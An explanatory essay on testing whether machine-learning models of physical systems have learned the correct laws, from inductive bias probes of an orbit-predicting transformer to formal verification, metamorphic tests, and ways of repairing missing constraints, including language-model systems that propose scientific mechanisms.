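Statistical tests compare a model with observations, so they cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same observations. A researcher who knows more about the system can test the model further by training it on a new task that should be easy if it has learned the right law, or by writing down a rule that any correct model must obey and looking for inputs that make the model break it.

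### A probe for a postulated law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling objects. A network that predicts orbits well could have learned either description, or neither. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of what such a network has learned, called an inductive bias probe. A model's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when many functions fit the few examples it is given.

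The researcher first postulates a law and lists the variables that determine what happens next under that law. These variables make up the state $\phi(x)$ of an input $x$. For a planet and its star, they are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then creates many small data sets in which the output depends only on the state, $y = g(\phi(x))$, with a different random function $g$ for each data set. Finally, the researcher fine-tunes a copy of the model on a data set $D$, giving it a short extra round of training that produces a new predictor $\hat m_D$.

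Several functions of the state can fit the same few examples, so the probe does not score individual predictions. It measures how alike the predictors' outputs are for pairs of new inputs. For orbits, the measure is

$$\hat I(x_i, x_j) = -\,\mathbb{E}_D\left[\bigl(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\bigr)^2\right],$$

which is near zero if the fine-tuned copies give the two inputs nearly the same output. An "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state, goes through the same procedure. If the network has learned the postulated law, it should treat the same pairs as similar that the oracle does.

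In one toy problem, a counter moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1, and each input is a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right, stay" both end at position 2, so an output that depends only on position must be the same for both. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, on such lists until its top choice for the next move was always legal. Fine-tuned copies of the model still often gave different outputs for lists that ended at the same position. They scored 0.48 for consistency on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

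### Good orbits, no law of gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation they account for) above 0.9999. One step ahead, its mean squared error was $1.9 \times 10^{-8}$, about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, its error was $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$, still about 1,000 times smaller than the error from that assumption.

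But in the probe, which used 100 data sets of 100 examples each, the fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested force directly. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true force vectors in our Solar System, the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They repeated the search on five random samples, which they call galaxies. Newton's law has the force $F$ proportional to $m_1 m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search could have returned this formula but never did:

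| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| True law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| Galaxy 1 | $\left[\sin\!\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right] \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| Galaxy 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| Galaxy 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| Galaxy 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from an oracle that received the true state, so the search procedure worked.

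Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. It seems more likely that its predictions followed no simple law and that the search fitted chance patterns in each sample. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 leave out distance and never vary by more than a factor of 1.9, because the cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1. The simulated orbits ranged in size from 0.3 to 42 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, so distance alone can change the true force about 20,000-fold.

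Another possible objection is that the transformer could not work out a planet's mass from positions alone, because a planet's path around a much heavier star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, while the oracle received that mass directly. Several parts of the experiment reduce this problem. The Solar System test rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the mass. The larger test included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Vafa and colleagues also trained a new transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals their masses, but the search still returned an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1 e^{-r}$.

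A model can score low on a probe and still have learned something about the state. On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on game records scored about the same for consistency as one without that training (0.70 and 0.71), and lower for distinguishing different boards (0.62 and 0.84). Yet when both learned to tell which player had more pieces, the one trained on game records was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. When Vafa and colleagues had a trained network reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right, which was all that predicting moves had required.

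### A better-trained network finds Kepler, then Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the training set-up caused much of this failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given the original transformer a separate label for each bin instead of numerical coordinates, so neighbouring bins were initially as unrelated as distant ones. The network had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that the best linear readout of position from its labels had an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor map of position can hardly calculate distance or its inverse square.

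In tests on a simpler one-dimensional problem, the error in this map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with numerical coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, probably because small errors build up when the network uses its own predictions as input. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, numerical coordinates predicted orbits more accurately than bins did at every data size they tested.

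This network still did not represent Newton's force precisely. When it could use 100 past positions, Liu and colleagues could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When they limited the network to the last two positions, the result reversed, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

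The reason for choosing two positions comes from the equation of motion. Over a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r(t + \Delta t) \approx 2\,\vec r(t) - \vec r(t - \Delta t) - \Delta t^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r(t)}{\|\vec r(t)\|^3},$$

where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $M$ the star's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of gravity. A network that has only two positions cannot fit an ellipse to a long history, so to predict accurately it has to calculate something equivalent to the last term.

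The two-position limit is thus an added constraint, and choosing it required knowing the answer. Ordinary testing would have favored a longer history, because networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately. The limit also depends on a simplification by Liu and colleagues, who used the same central mass in every simulation, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the star's mass from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. If the mass is unknown, two positions do not determine the third, because a heavier star would bend the same initial motion more sharply. The network would need at least one more position to work out the mass.

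The two papers also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which show whether a quantity can be read from a network's internal activity. They did not repeat the fine-tuning test, which shows whether the network uses that quantity on a new task, so these results don't show whether the two-position network would pass that test.

The reply undermines any general claim that transformers cannot learn Newtonian structure, and it shows that the nonsensical formulas came from a network with an avoidable limitation. But it supports the narrower claim that a network can predict accurately without having learned the force law. Even after Liu and colleagues had fixed the coordinates, the more accurate network fitted ellipses.

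### Searching every input for a broken rule

The inductive bias probe requires a complete list of state variables. Engineers often lack such a list but can state a few conditions that a sensible model must meet. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, shows how a computer can check such conditions for every possible input.

Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake liquefies wet soil and the ground slides towards an open edge such as a riverbank. Kumar trained models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. They predict whether a site spread from the depth of its groundwater, its distance from an open edge, its slope and the strength of shaking, measured as a fraction of gravity ($g$). He wrote four rules:

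- **Deep water:** if groundwater is more than 5 m down, do not predict spreading.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Distance:** more than 2.5 km from an open edge, with shaking below 0.35 $g$, do not predict spreading.
- **Flat ground:** the same as the distance rule, but only where the slope is below 0.1%.

The main model, built with the software XGBoost, adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees and predicts spreading if the total is positive. To check the deep-water rule, a program called an SMT solver looks for an input $x$ that breaks it:

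$$\text{depth}(x) > 5 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{100} h_t(x) > 0,$$

where $\beta_0$ is a constant and $h_t$ is the output of tree $t$. Each tree has a limited number of possible outputs, so the solver can reason about whole regions of inputs at once.

Kumar illustrates this with two trees. Where groundwater is deep, the first tree gives $-0.1$ for shaking below 0.42 $g$ and $0.05$ otherwise. The second gives $0.2$ within 1 km of an open edge and $-0.3$ further away. The four possible totals are $0.1$, $-0.4$, $0.25$ and $-0.25$. Two are positive, so the rule fails, and any site in the region for either positive total is a counterexample. Four negative totals would have proved the rule for every site with deep groundwater.

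The next table gives the results for the full models. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) adds up separate curves for each input and for pairs of inputs. The constraints forced the predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input increased.

| Model | Deep water | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 82.5% |
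| XGBoost, three inputs constrained | broken | proved | broken | broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | broken | broken | broken | broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, shaking constrained | broken | proved | broken | broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, all four inputs constrained | broken | proved | proved | proved | 67.2% |

The constraints fixed the violations of the shaking rule because that rule concerns the direction in which risk changes. The deep-water rule sets a threshold, so a model whose predicted risk always falls with depth can still break it by predicting spreading at 5 m. The last model broke this rule only narrowly, with a predicted probability of 50.3% at one site.

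The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks. About 58% of the sites did not spread, so always predicting "no spreading" would be right about that often. The unconstrained XGBoost model beats that baseline by about 24 percentage points, and the constrained one by only 11. None of the 33 variants Kumar trained combined more than 80% accuracy with full compliance.

The data may explain part of this drop in score. All the sites experienced the same earthquake, so the strength of shaking may act as a marker for location and soil type, which are not model inputs. Weaker shaking might then coincide with softer ground and more spreading. A constraint that correctly describes the effect of shaking would stop a model from using that marker, and so lower its score on other sites from the same earthquake.

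A solver can find violations that sampling misses. Kumar tested the unconstrained XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion inputs and found no violation of the distance rule, but the solver found one in 0.19 seconds. That violation was confined to a strip about 5 m wide just past the 2.5 km limit, where the predicted probability of spreading was 54%. The solver's result does not show how large or likely a violation is. In a more serious counterexample, the model predicted a 91% probability of spreading despite groundwater 5.65 m down. SHAP, a popular tool for explaining predictions, ranked groundwater as the least important of the four inputs there, so an engineer relying on it could easily have accepted the prediction.

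Kumar stresses that a correct model must obey the rules, but that a model can obey all of them and still be wrong. In the extreme case, a model that always predicts "no spreading" satisfies all four rules and misses every site that spread. The proofs also cover only the range of inputs Kumar specified, and thresholds that suit Christchurch may not suit other places.

### Changing an input and checking the response

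The shaking rule compares two predictions for the same site, and this kind of comparison doesn't need a solver. In metamorphic testing, a researcher changes an input in a way that should have a known effect, reruns the model, and checks whether the output changed as expected. The researcher doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. Earlier sections described two tests of this kind, which used mutated binding sites and uniformly warmed oceans.

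Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, applied the method to river flow. One of their tests raised the temperature by 1 °C and left precipitation alone:

$$\Delta Q_T = Q(P,\, T + 1\,^\circ\mathrm{C}) - Q(P, T),$$

where $Q$ is the predicted flow, $P$ the precipitation and $T$ the temperature. In warm, low-lying river basins with little snow, more water should evaporate, so the flow should fall. They compared two conventional models with an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward from earlier days, in basins where all three fitted past flows very well.

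The conventional models predicted less water, apart from brief shifts in the timing of floods. The LSTM often predicted more, especially during floods. It had trained on 671 basins across the United States and may have learned this response from snowy mountain basins, where warmth brings meltwater. When Reichert and colleagues retrained it only on basins with an average elevation below 300 m, the response became mostly negative, as expected, so the more varied training data had made this response worse. All the versions fitted the historical record well, so the usual tests could not show which one had the right response.

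In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) turned such tests into a benchmark of 37 experiments on the conservation of mass, energy and momentum. They show why it is needed with a simple model that has a hidden loss of 15% of its water. The model still scored 0.93 on a standard measure for river flow, where 1 is perfect and guidelines rate anything above 0.75 as very good. A model that conserves water scored 0.97.

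Each experiment was itself tested, and had to pass at least one model with exact physics and fail at least one with a deliberate fault. One faulty model capped daily runoff at 25 mm, and a test with extreme storms caught it in only 6 of 10 randomly generated weather sequences. The benchmark therefore uses three sequences and requires a model to pass all of them. Of the 120 possible sets of three from those 10, 116 would have caught the fault.

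An LSTM developed for flood forecasting failed 6 of the 11 experiments that applied to it. In one, the largest storm was increased up to tenfold, and the network predicted that only 35 mm of the 526 mm of added rain would run off, although the soil could hold no more than 320 mm. Another failure looks more like misuse, because the network has no input for the length of a time step. When the weather came in hourly instead of daily steps, it treated each hourly value as a daily one, and its runoff for the same month changed greatly. Li and colleagues also caution that the river basin and its weather are invented, so a failure can mean that the network is far outside its training data as well as that it violates physics.

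Five versions of a network with built-in mass conservation balanced their water budgets to within 0.001% of precipitation, but each failed between two and six other experiments. In one version, a storm produced less runoff on wet ground than on dry ground. Conventional models did about as well overall as AI-based models, passing 76% of the experiments that applied to them, compared with 74%.

### When the expected relation is wrong

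A metamorphic test can also fail a good model if the relation it checks does not hold. A separate group (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*) therefore screens each relation before using it. The relation must have a physical or software basis, the change to the input must preserve the conditions the relation depends on, and the tolerance must exceed the measurement error.

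They mainly studied a network that predicts the flow of a fluid around a cylinder, with a typical error of about 2% after one step. Reflecting the whole set-up from top to bottom should reflect the flow. But the cylinder was slightly off-centre and the grid was uneven, so an exact comparison would have counted differences in the geometry as errors by the network. On a perfectly symmetrical grid, where the relation does hold, the prediction for the reflected set-up differed from the reflection of the original prediction by more than the size of the flow itself. That grid had no cylinder, so the result shows that the network had not learned the symmetry, but it does not show how large the error would be in normal use.

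The screening had a different result for air moving past a wing at close to the speed of sound. In an incompressible fluid, the flow out of each small region must equal the flow in. Air at that speed compresses, and its density varied by a factor of about 2.25 across the simulation. Using the incompressible rule would have penalised correct predictions.

Even valid relations can miss large errors. Li, Yang and colleagues planted ten faults in the network's pipeline and checked three relations, which together caught five. One fault set the vertical velocity to zero. The tests caught it in all six trained copies of the network when it affected 99% of the grid points, but in none when it affected every point. Reflection reverses the vertical velocity, which leaves zero unchanged, so a prediction with no vertical motion anywhere passes the mirror test perfectly. A direct comparison with the true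 flow would expose this fault.

### The knowledge each method needs

These methods draw on different kinds of outside knowledge, and they also need different access to the model:

| Method | What the researcher must know | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive bias probe | All the variables that make up the state | Fine-tuning many copies |
| Linear probe | The quantity to look for, with its true values | Internal activity |
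| Solver check | An exact rule, its thresholds and the range of inputs | The full model, in a form the solver can handle |
| Metamorphic test | How the output should respond to a change, and when | Running the model |

Metamorphic tests require the least information, since knowing the direction of a response may be enough. This makes them practical for large models whose internals only their owners can inspect, but a finite set of runs cannot prove that a relation always holds. A solver can prove it, though so far mainly for simple models such as decision trees. Kumar notes that similar checks on neural networks are possible but take more computation.

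The inductive bias probe is the broadest test because it checks the whole postulated state at once instead of one consequence of it. It is also the hardest to use when nobody yet knows the right scientific variables. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that future methods try to infer from a model's behaviour which variables it relies on.

Expert knowledge can also be wrong, which is partly why Reichert and colleagues compare several kinds of model. If only one model departs from the expected response, and its response changes with the training data, as the LSTM's did, the error is more likely to be in the model than in the experts' expectation. If all the models give similar responses that differ from what the experts expected, the models may share a flaw or the experts may have overlooked a mechanism. Reichert and colleagues consider this outcome the most difficult because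 settling it may take new research on the river basin.

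## What should be done once a missing constraint is found?

How to repair a model that fails a test depends on how much its builders know about what it lacks. If a frictionless model overpredicts a machine's output, for example, they might know the exact law of friction, or only that a straight line doesn't fit the data.

| What the builders know | Suitable repair | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule, and that it always applies | Build it into the model | If the rule is wrong, training cannot remove the error |
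| What kind of errors the simulator makes | Add an error term | The term absorbs the effect of interest |
| Which measurements the simulator gets wrong | Rely on the others | Less information |
| Several explanations that fit equally well | Collect data on which they disagree | The experiment may be impossible |
| Only that something is missing | Search for a new mechanism | Many wrong mechanisms also fit |

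### Building the rule in

If the builders know the rule exactly, they can enforce it by projection, which replaces a prediction $z$ with the nearest state that obeys the rule:

$$\Pi_C(z) = \arg\min_{x \in C} \|x - z\|^2,$$

where $C$ is the set of states that the rule allows.

Suppose a network predicts that three tanks hold 4.5, 0.3 and 7.2 kg of water, for a total of 12.0 kg, but the builders know the total is 10.5 kg. The smallest change that restores the total takes 0.5 kg from each tank, which leaves 4.0, −0.2 and 6.7 kg. The second tank can't hold a negative amount, but raising it to zero would make the total wrong again. The nearest state that obeys both rules is 3.9, 0 and 6.6 kg. A method that enforces several rules therefore has to satisfy them together, usually by cycling through them until all hold.

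If the rules are correct and $C$ is convex (any mixture of two allowed states is also allowed), projection never moves a prediction further from the truth. Suppose the tanks really hold 5.0, 0.5 and 5.0 kg. Projection then reduces the distance to the truth only from 2.3 to 2.0 kg, and it makes the prediction for the first tank worse, because we cannot tell from the total which tank's prediction was wrong.

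Enforcing a wrong rule does more damage than leaving it out. Suppose an unknown pipe has added 2 kg, so the tanks hold 5.0, 0.5 and 7.0 kg. The original prediction was only 0.6 kg from the truth, but projecting it onto the assumed total of 10.5 kg increases the distance to 1.3 kg. Any prediction with that total must be at least $2/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.15$ kg from the truth, so more training cannot solve the problem. If projection removes water day after day, the builders should check for a missing inflow.

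### Does projection eliminate hallucinations?

*Learning Under Laws* describes a neural solver for differential equations that uses projection and, according to its subtitle, "eliminates hallucinations". "Hallucinations" here mainly refers to physically impossible predictions, such as mass appearing from nowhere. The projections add about 10–12% to the computation needed for training.

The reported results are for Burgers' equation in one dimension, with a little viscosity and 128 grid cells. (The abstract also mentions the Euler equations for gases, but the conclusion lists them as future work.) Two versions of the network differed in how many steps ahead they had to predict during training:

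| Training | Mean squared error after 1 step | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | $9.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Gradually increased to eight steps | $1.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

Both versions kept the drift in the conserved total below $10^{-9}$, but the first version's error still grew almost 300-fold over 40 steps. The paper calls this "lawful hallucination", meaning errors that obey the rules but gradually distort the solution. Training on longer sequences reduced the final error almost fivefold. Both versions used projection, so the improvement came from the change in training.

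The tests also did not check whether the solver selects the physical fan over the unphysical jump described earlier, because Burgers' equation with viscosity has only one solution. The solver penalises entropy violations during training and removes them afterwards. Depending on the run, 19–31% of cells had positive entropy production, which the paper attributes to the network's output before projection. This figure is hard to interpret because, with viscosity, the exact solution can also have positive entropy production in some places.

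Projection eliminates violations only of the rules that the model's builders supply. It is the right repair for a known conservation law with a complete budget, but users who need accurate shock locations must still test those separately.

### Adding an error term

Builders who cannot write down the missing rule may still know that reality will differ from the simulator. They can allow for that difference, for example with a discrepancy term like the one in the simple machine's equation. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (Ward, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) develops a version of this approach for neural networks trained on simulations.

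Their method treats the observed summaries $y$ as a corrupted version of summaries $x$ that the simulator could have produced. The posterior for the parameters $\theta$ is then

$$p(\theta \mid y) = \int p(\theta \mid x)\, p(x \mid y)\, dx.$$

In practice, a computer draws many plausible "cleaned" versions of the data, feeds each one to the trained network, and pools the answers.

The error model initially assumes a 50% chance that the simulator reproduces a given summary correctly. If it does, the observed and simulated values differ by about 0.01 standard deviations. Otherwise, the error comes from a much wider distribution, in which half of the errors are below 0.25 standard deviations but a few are enormous. The method then uses the data to calculate the probability that each summary's error came from the wide distribution, which suggests where the simulator is wrong.

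We can apply these settings to the machine measured at $x = 2$ and $x = 4$, where an ideal network trained without friction gives an efficiency of 0.552 ± 0.002. With a uniform prior on efficiency from 0 to 1, about 38% of the new posterior lies close to 0.59, the answer if only the first measurement is right, and another 38% lies close to 0.54, the answer if only the second is right. The remaining quarter is spread widely, and only about 2% of the total lies above the true value of 0.65.

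This is a large improvement on ± 0.002, but the estimate is still too low. The method assumes that errors do not depend on the parameters and are equally likely to be positive or negative, whereas friction always lowers the output, and lowers it more when the machine is efficient. The method also gives each measurement a 62% chance of being wrong, barely above the initial 50%, because two measurements are not enough to tell which one is wrong.

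Ward and colleagues tested their method on examples with deliberately introduced faults. It performed well across the examples, while the standard method gave misleading and erratic posteriors.

### Learning the error from many observations

A single data set contains little information about how a simulator goes wrong. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead use real observations of many objects, such as stars, without needing to know the true parameters for any of them.

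One method first trains one network to imitate the simulator and another to estimate the simulator's parameters. It then adjusts an error model and the second network together to make the real observations as probable as possible under the simulator plus error. Finally, it holds the error model constant, adds its errors to new simulations, and uses those simulations to refine the parameter estimates.

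O'Callaghan and colleagues' tests included data far from anything the simulator produces and signals weaker than it predicts. The method outperformed earlier ones on several measures and gave better-calibrated posteriors. But they point out that it finds only the best error model of the kind the researcher has chosen, and does not guarantee that a 90% interval will contain the true value 90% of the time. They also assume that the parameters keep their physical meaning despite the simulator's faults.

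The two error models tested are both bell curves centred on the simulator's output, one with the same spread everywhere and the other with a spread that depends on the parameters. Neither can represent a loss that always goes in one direction, such as the loss from friction, but the method would also accept an error model that can.

An error term can also absorb the effect that researchers want to measure. Suppose a physicist measures an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. That is a five-sigma result, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics. If the physicist adds an error term for a shared offset with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same measurement becomes only about a one-sigma result. More readings from the same instrument would not help, because they all share the offset. An error term is therefore safest when independent evidence, such as a calibration of the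 instrument, limits its size.

### Using measurements the fault barely affects

When researchers know which part of a simulator is unreliable, they can base their estimates on data that depend little on that part, as the galaxy-survey team did by leaving out the smallest scales.

Huang and colleagues proposed a way to automate this in 2023. Their method trains a network $h$ to summarise the data, and penalises summaries that differ between simulations and real observations:

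$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(\theta \mid h(x_{\text{sim}}))\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\left[h(x_{\text{sim}}),\, h(x_{\text{obs}})\right].$$

The first term is the usual loss for neural inference, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty, which uses the maximum mean discrepancy. O'Callaghan and colleagues object that researchers must tune such trade-offs by hand.

This repair also conflicts with the misspecification test that compares summaries, because it is meant to remove the mismatch that the test detects. A researcher who uses the repair's summaries for estimation therefore needs different summaries to check the simulator.

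Agreement between real and simulated summaries is also not enough. For the simple machine, the summary that gives 0.552 already looks normal, so a penalty on mismatch would not rule it out.

Knowing how friction behaves leads to a better choice. At low effort, the loss grows roughly with the square of the effort, so it is about four times as large at $x = 4$ as at $x = 2$. In the combination

$$z_1 - \tfrac{1}{4} z_2,$$

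where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the outputs at those efforts, most of the loss cancels. Without friction this equals the efficiency exactly, and for the real machine it gives 0.640, close to the true 0.65. The cost is precision. With noise of 0.01 in each measurement, the standard error is about 0.010, compared with 0.002 for the summary that is best when there is no friction.

### Collecting data that separate the explanations

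When several explanations fit the existing data, the most reliable repair is usually to add an observation for which they predict different results. The simulations with random CO2 provided such observations for ACE. The best measurement is often outside the range people normally study.

For example, the frictionless line fitted between $x = 0$ and 4 predicts 5.7 units of work at $x = 10$, but the machine produces 4.3. With noise of 0.25, a single measurement there differs from the prediction by more than five standard deviations. At $x = 4$ the prediction and the output differ by only 0.1, so equally strong evidence would require nearly 190 measurements.

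Recording the right causes can matter as much as the range of the data. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) uses a simulated larval zebrafish, whose nervous system the researchers know completely, to test methods for recovering the rules that govern its neurons. In practice, the neurons' past activity was not enough to identify those rules. Researchers also had to supply what the fish saw, because different circuits can produce similar activity until a new stimulus reaches them.

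This kind of repair is not always possible. For example, a drug trial that would distinguish between two explanations may be unethical. It is then better to report the answer under each explanation than to let the training procedure select one.

### When a repair hides a discovery

A mismatch between a model and the data may be evidence of something new. In the nineteenth century, Newtonian calculations could not account for a small part of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, a discrepancy now put at about 43 arcseconds per century. A Newtonian model with a flexible error term could have predicted Mercury's position very well, but the mismatch was real, and Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it in 1915.

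Training a model thoroughly on established theory can create a similar problem. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues tested this in cosmology in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025). The study appeared in the *Journal of Cosmology and Astroparticle Physics* in June 2026, according to Hayadan's *Artificial intelligence learned the laws of the universe*.

The standard model of cosmology describes a universe of ordinary matter, cold dark matter and dark energy. The team trained a network on 22,000 simulations of such universes, with massless neutrinos, to estimate five parameters from the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clumps at each scale. They then fine-tuned the network on a second set of at most 1,400 simulations, in which neutrinos had mass, and compared it with networks trained only on the second set.

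Pretraining usually helped. With the ordinary power spectrum, the pretrained network needed almost ten times fewer new simulations to reach the same total error. With the "marked" power spectrum, which is more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining again reduced the total error across all parameters, but it worsened the estimates of neutrino mass and of $\sigma_8$, the measure of how unevenly matter is spread.

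Massive neutrinos reduce clumping at small scales, much as a lower $\sigma_8$ does. Neutrino mass never varied in the pretraining simulations, so small-scale changes were good evidence about $\sigma_8$. The network had to unlearn part of this connection. After fine-tuning on 50 simulations, it relied more on large scales to estimate $\sigma_8$, and its response to small scales had reversed direction. The ordinary power spectrum contains less information about neutrino mass, so it caused less confusion between the two parameters.

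Of the network designs tested, freezing the pretrained network and training a new one on its internal features worked worst, because those features suited the standard model. The best design included spare outputs during pretraining, which the team later assigned to the new parameters. With this design, pretraining also reduced the total error for simulations with modified gravity and for one of two kinds of unusual starting conditions in the early universe.

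In this experiment, Krishnaraj and colleagues gave the network labelled examples of universes with massive neutrinos, but nobody could supply such labels in a search for unknown physics. The study therefore shows that prior training can make a new effect harder to learn, but not that a network has missed a real discovery. The researchers also used small networks that estimated a single value for each parameter, though they expect similar results from networks that give full posteriors.

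A sensible precaution is to train one network from scratch for comparison, even if it is less accurate overall. Researchers who use projection or an error term can keep the uncorrected results and publish the size of the corrections. If a correction grows with energy or distance, someone with a theory to explain it may then notice.

### Adding terms to a known equation

Researchers can also look for the missing mechanism. The simplest automated methods keep the known equation and add either terms from a list or a neural network that learns the remainder.

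Adding a squared term to the simple machine's equation makes it $\theta x + c x^2$. Fitting this to plentiful data between $x = 0$ and 4 gives an efficiency of 0.642, much closer to the true value of 0.65 than the straight line's 0.566. Using a cubed term instead gives 0.610. Both curves stay within about 0.02 of the true output throughout that range, so noisy measurements would hardly help to tell them apart.

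Neither equation is the real law of friction. At $x = 20$, the equation with the squared term predicts an output of 2.7, while the machine produces 6.5. So a repaired model can recover a parameter fairly well and still predict poorly far from the data.

*Position* argues that this problem is general in high-dimensional observational data, where even a coherent explanation is not enough to show that a model has found the right mechanism. It describes large language models as an especially hazardous case.

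### AI systems that propose mechanisms

Language models can search for whole programs, whereas older methods choose terms from a list. In Anthropic's *Teaching AI to build scientific models* (2026), Jakob Macke, Daniel Gedon and Stefan Wahl discuss how AI is beginning to change the way scientific models are built and interpreted. They and other colleagues had already tested a system called ModelSMC, which *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

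ModelSMC keeps a population of candidate simulators, each written as computer code. In every round, a language model revises some of them, using feedback on how earlier versions performed. The system then gives each candidate $m$ the weight

$$w(m) \propto \prod_j \int p(x_j \mid m, \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta,$$

which measures how probable the candidate makes the observations $x_j$, averaged over its unknown parameters $\theta$. Candidates with low weights tend to drop out.

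The most relevant test used an existing model of how the kidneys regulate potassium in the blood. Wahl and colleagues replaced its equation for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC then had to repair the model using measurements from people on four diets, which combined high or low potassium with high or low sodium. Each diet had one potassium and one aldosterone value at each of five times, for a total of 40 numbers.

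Every run favoured a narrow family of feedback mechanisms whose form closely matched the equation the team had removed. The system therefore recovered a withheld mechanism from very little data. But the original equation was an empirical fit published in 2022, so it or something similar may have been in the language model's training data. The repaired simulator also matched the potassium and aldosterone measurements well, but the search had used those measurements, so data from a fifth diet would be a stronger test.

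In another experiment, ModelSMC extended a standard model of how neurons fire, using ten real recordings. In nine of ten runs, the best type of extension included a slow potassium current, which improved the timing of successive spikes. This is plausible, since physiologists know that such currents slow a neuron's firing. However, several combinations with other currents worked about as well, and nobody knew the correct model for these cells.

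A simpler version of the system, which repeatedly revised a single candidate, found better-fitting models than the population-based version on all three of the paper's main tasks. Keeping a population of candidates is still useful because it shows which rival mechanisms remain plausible. In a separate test without a language model, the selection procedure reliably picked the correct model from 20 candidates. But it can only select from the candidates it is given, and Wahl and colleagues identify the language model's ability to propose the right mechanism as a bottleneck.

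Druga (2026), in *Programmatic Discovery of Physical Dynamics*, tests a related system, AutoSim, in which coding agents write, run and revise simulation programs. Among the learned methods compared, AutoSim had the lowest typical error at the end of the prediction period on 9 of 20 physical data sets. A manual audit of three programs identified the physical terms they contained. Such programs are easier to check than a neural network, but a readable term can still be wrong. The 13 scientists Druga interviewed wanted checks of physical plausibility and tests on independent data before trusting such models.

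The simulated zebrafish provides a harder test of recovery because the true circuit is known. Programs found by a language model had the best accuracy on ordinary test data but failed on new visual stimuli. Constraining the search with information about the circuit's structure, which the activity data had not supplied, made it possible to recover the mechanism. *NIMMGen* (Guan, Datta and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests of AI-written models were too simple to show whether the models are reliable in practice, and proposes a more realistic evaluation for models that combine known equations with neural networks.

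As these systems get better at proposing mechanisms, checking the proposals may take up more of scientists' time. The Transmitter's *Models at the speed of thought* compares the situation to the 1860s, when the spectroscope led to a wave of proposed chemical elements. Helium, first identified from a line in sunlight, turned out to be real, but coronium, proposed to explain a green line from the Sun's outer atmosphere, did not. Physicists only showed in the 1940s that the green line came from iron that had lost half of its electrons.
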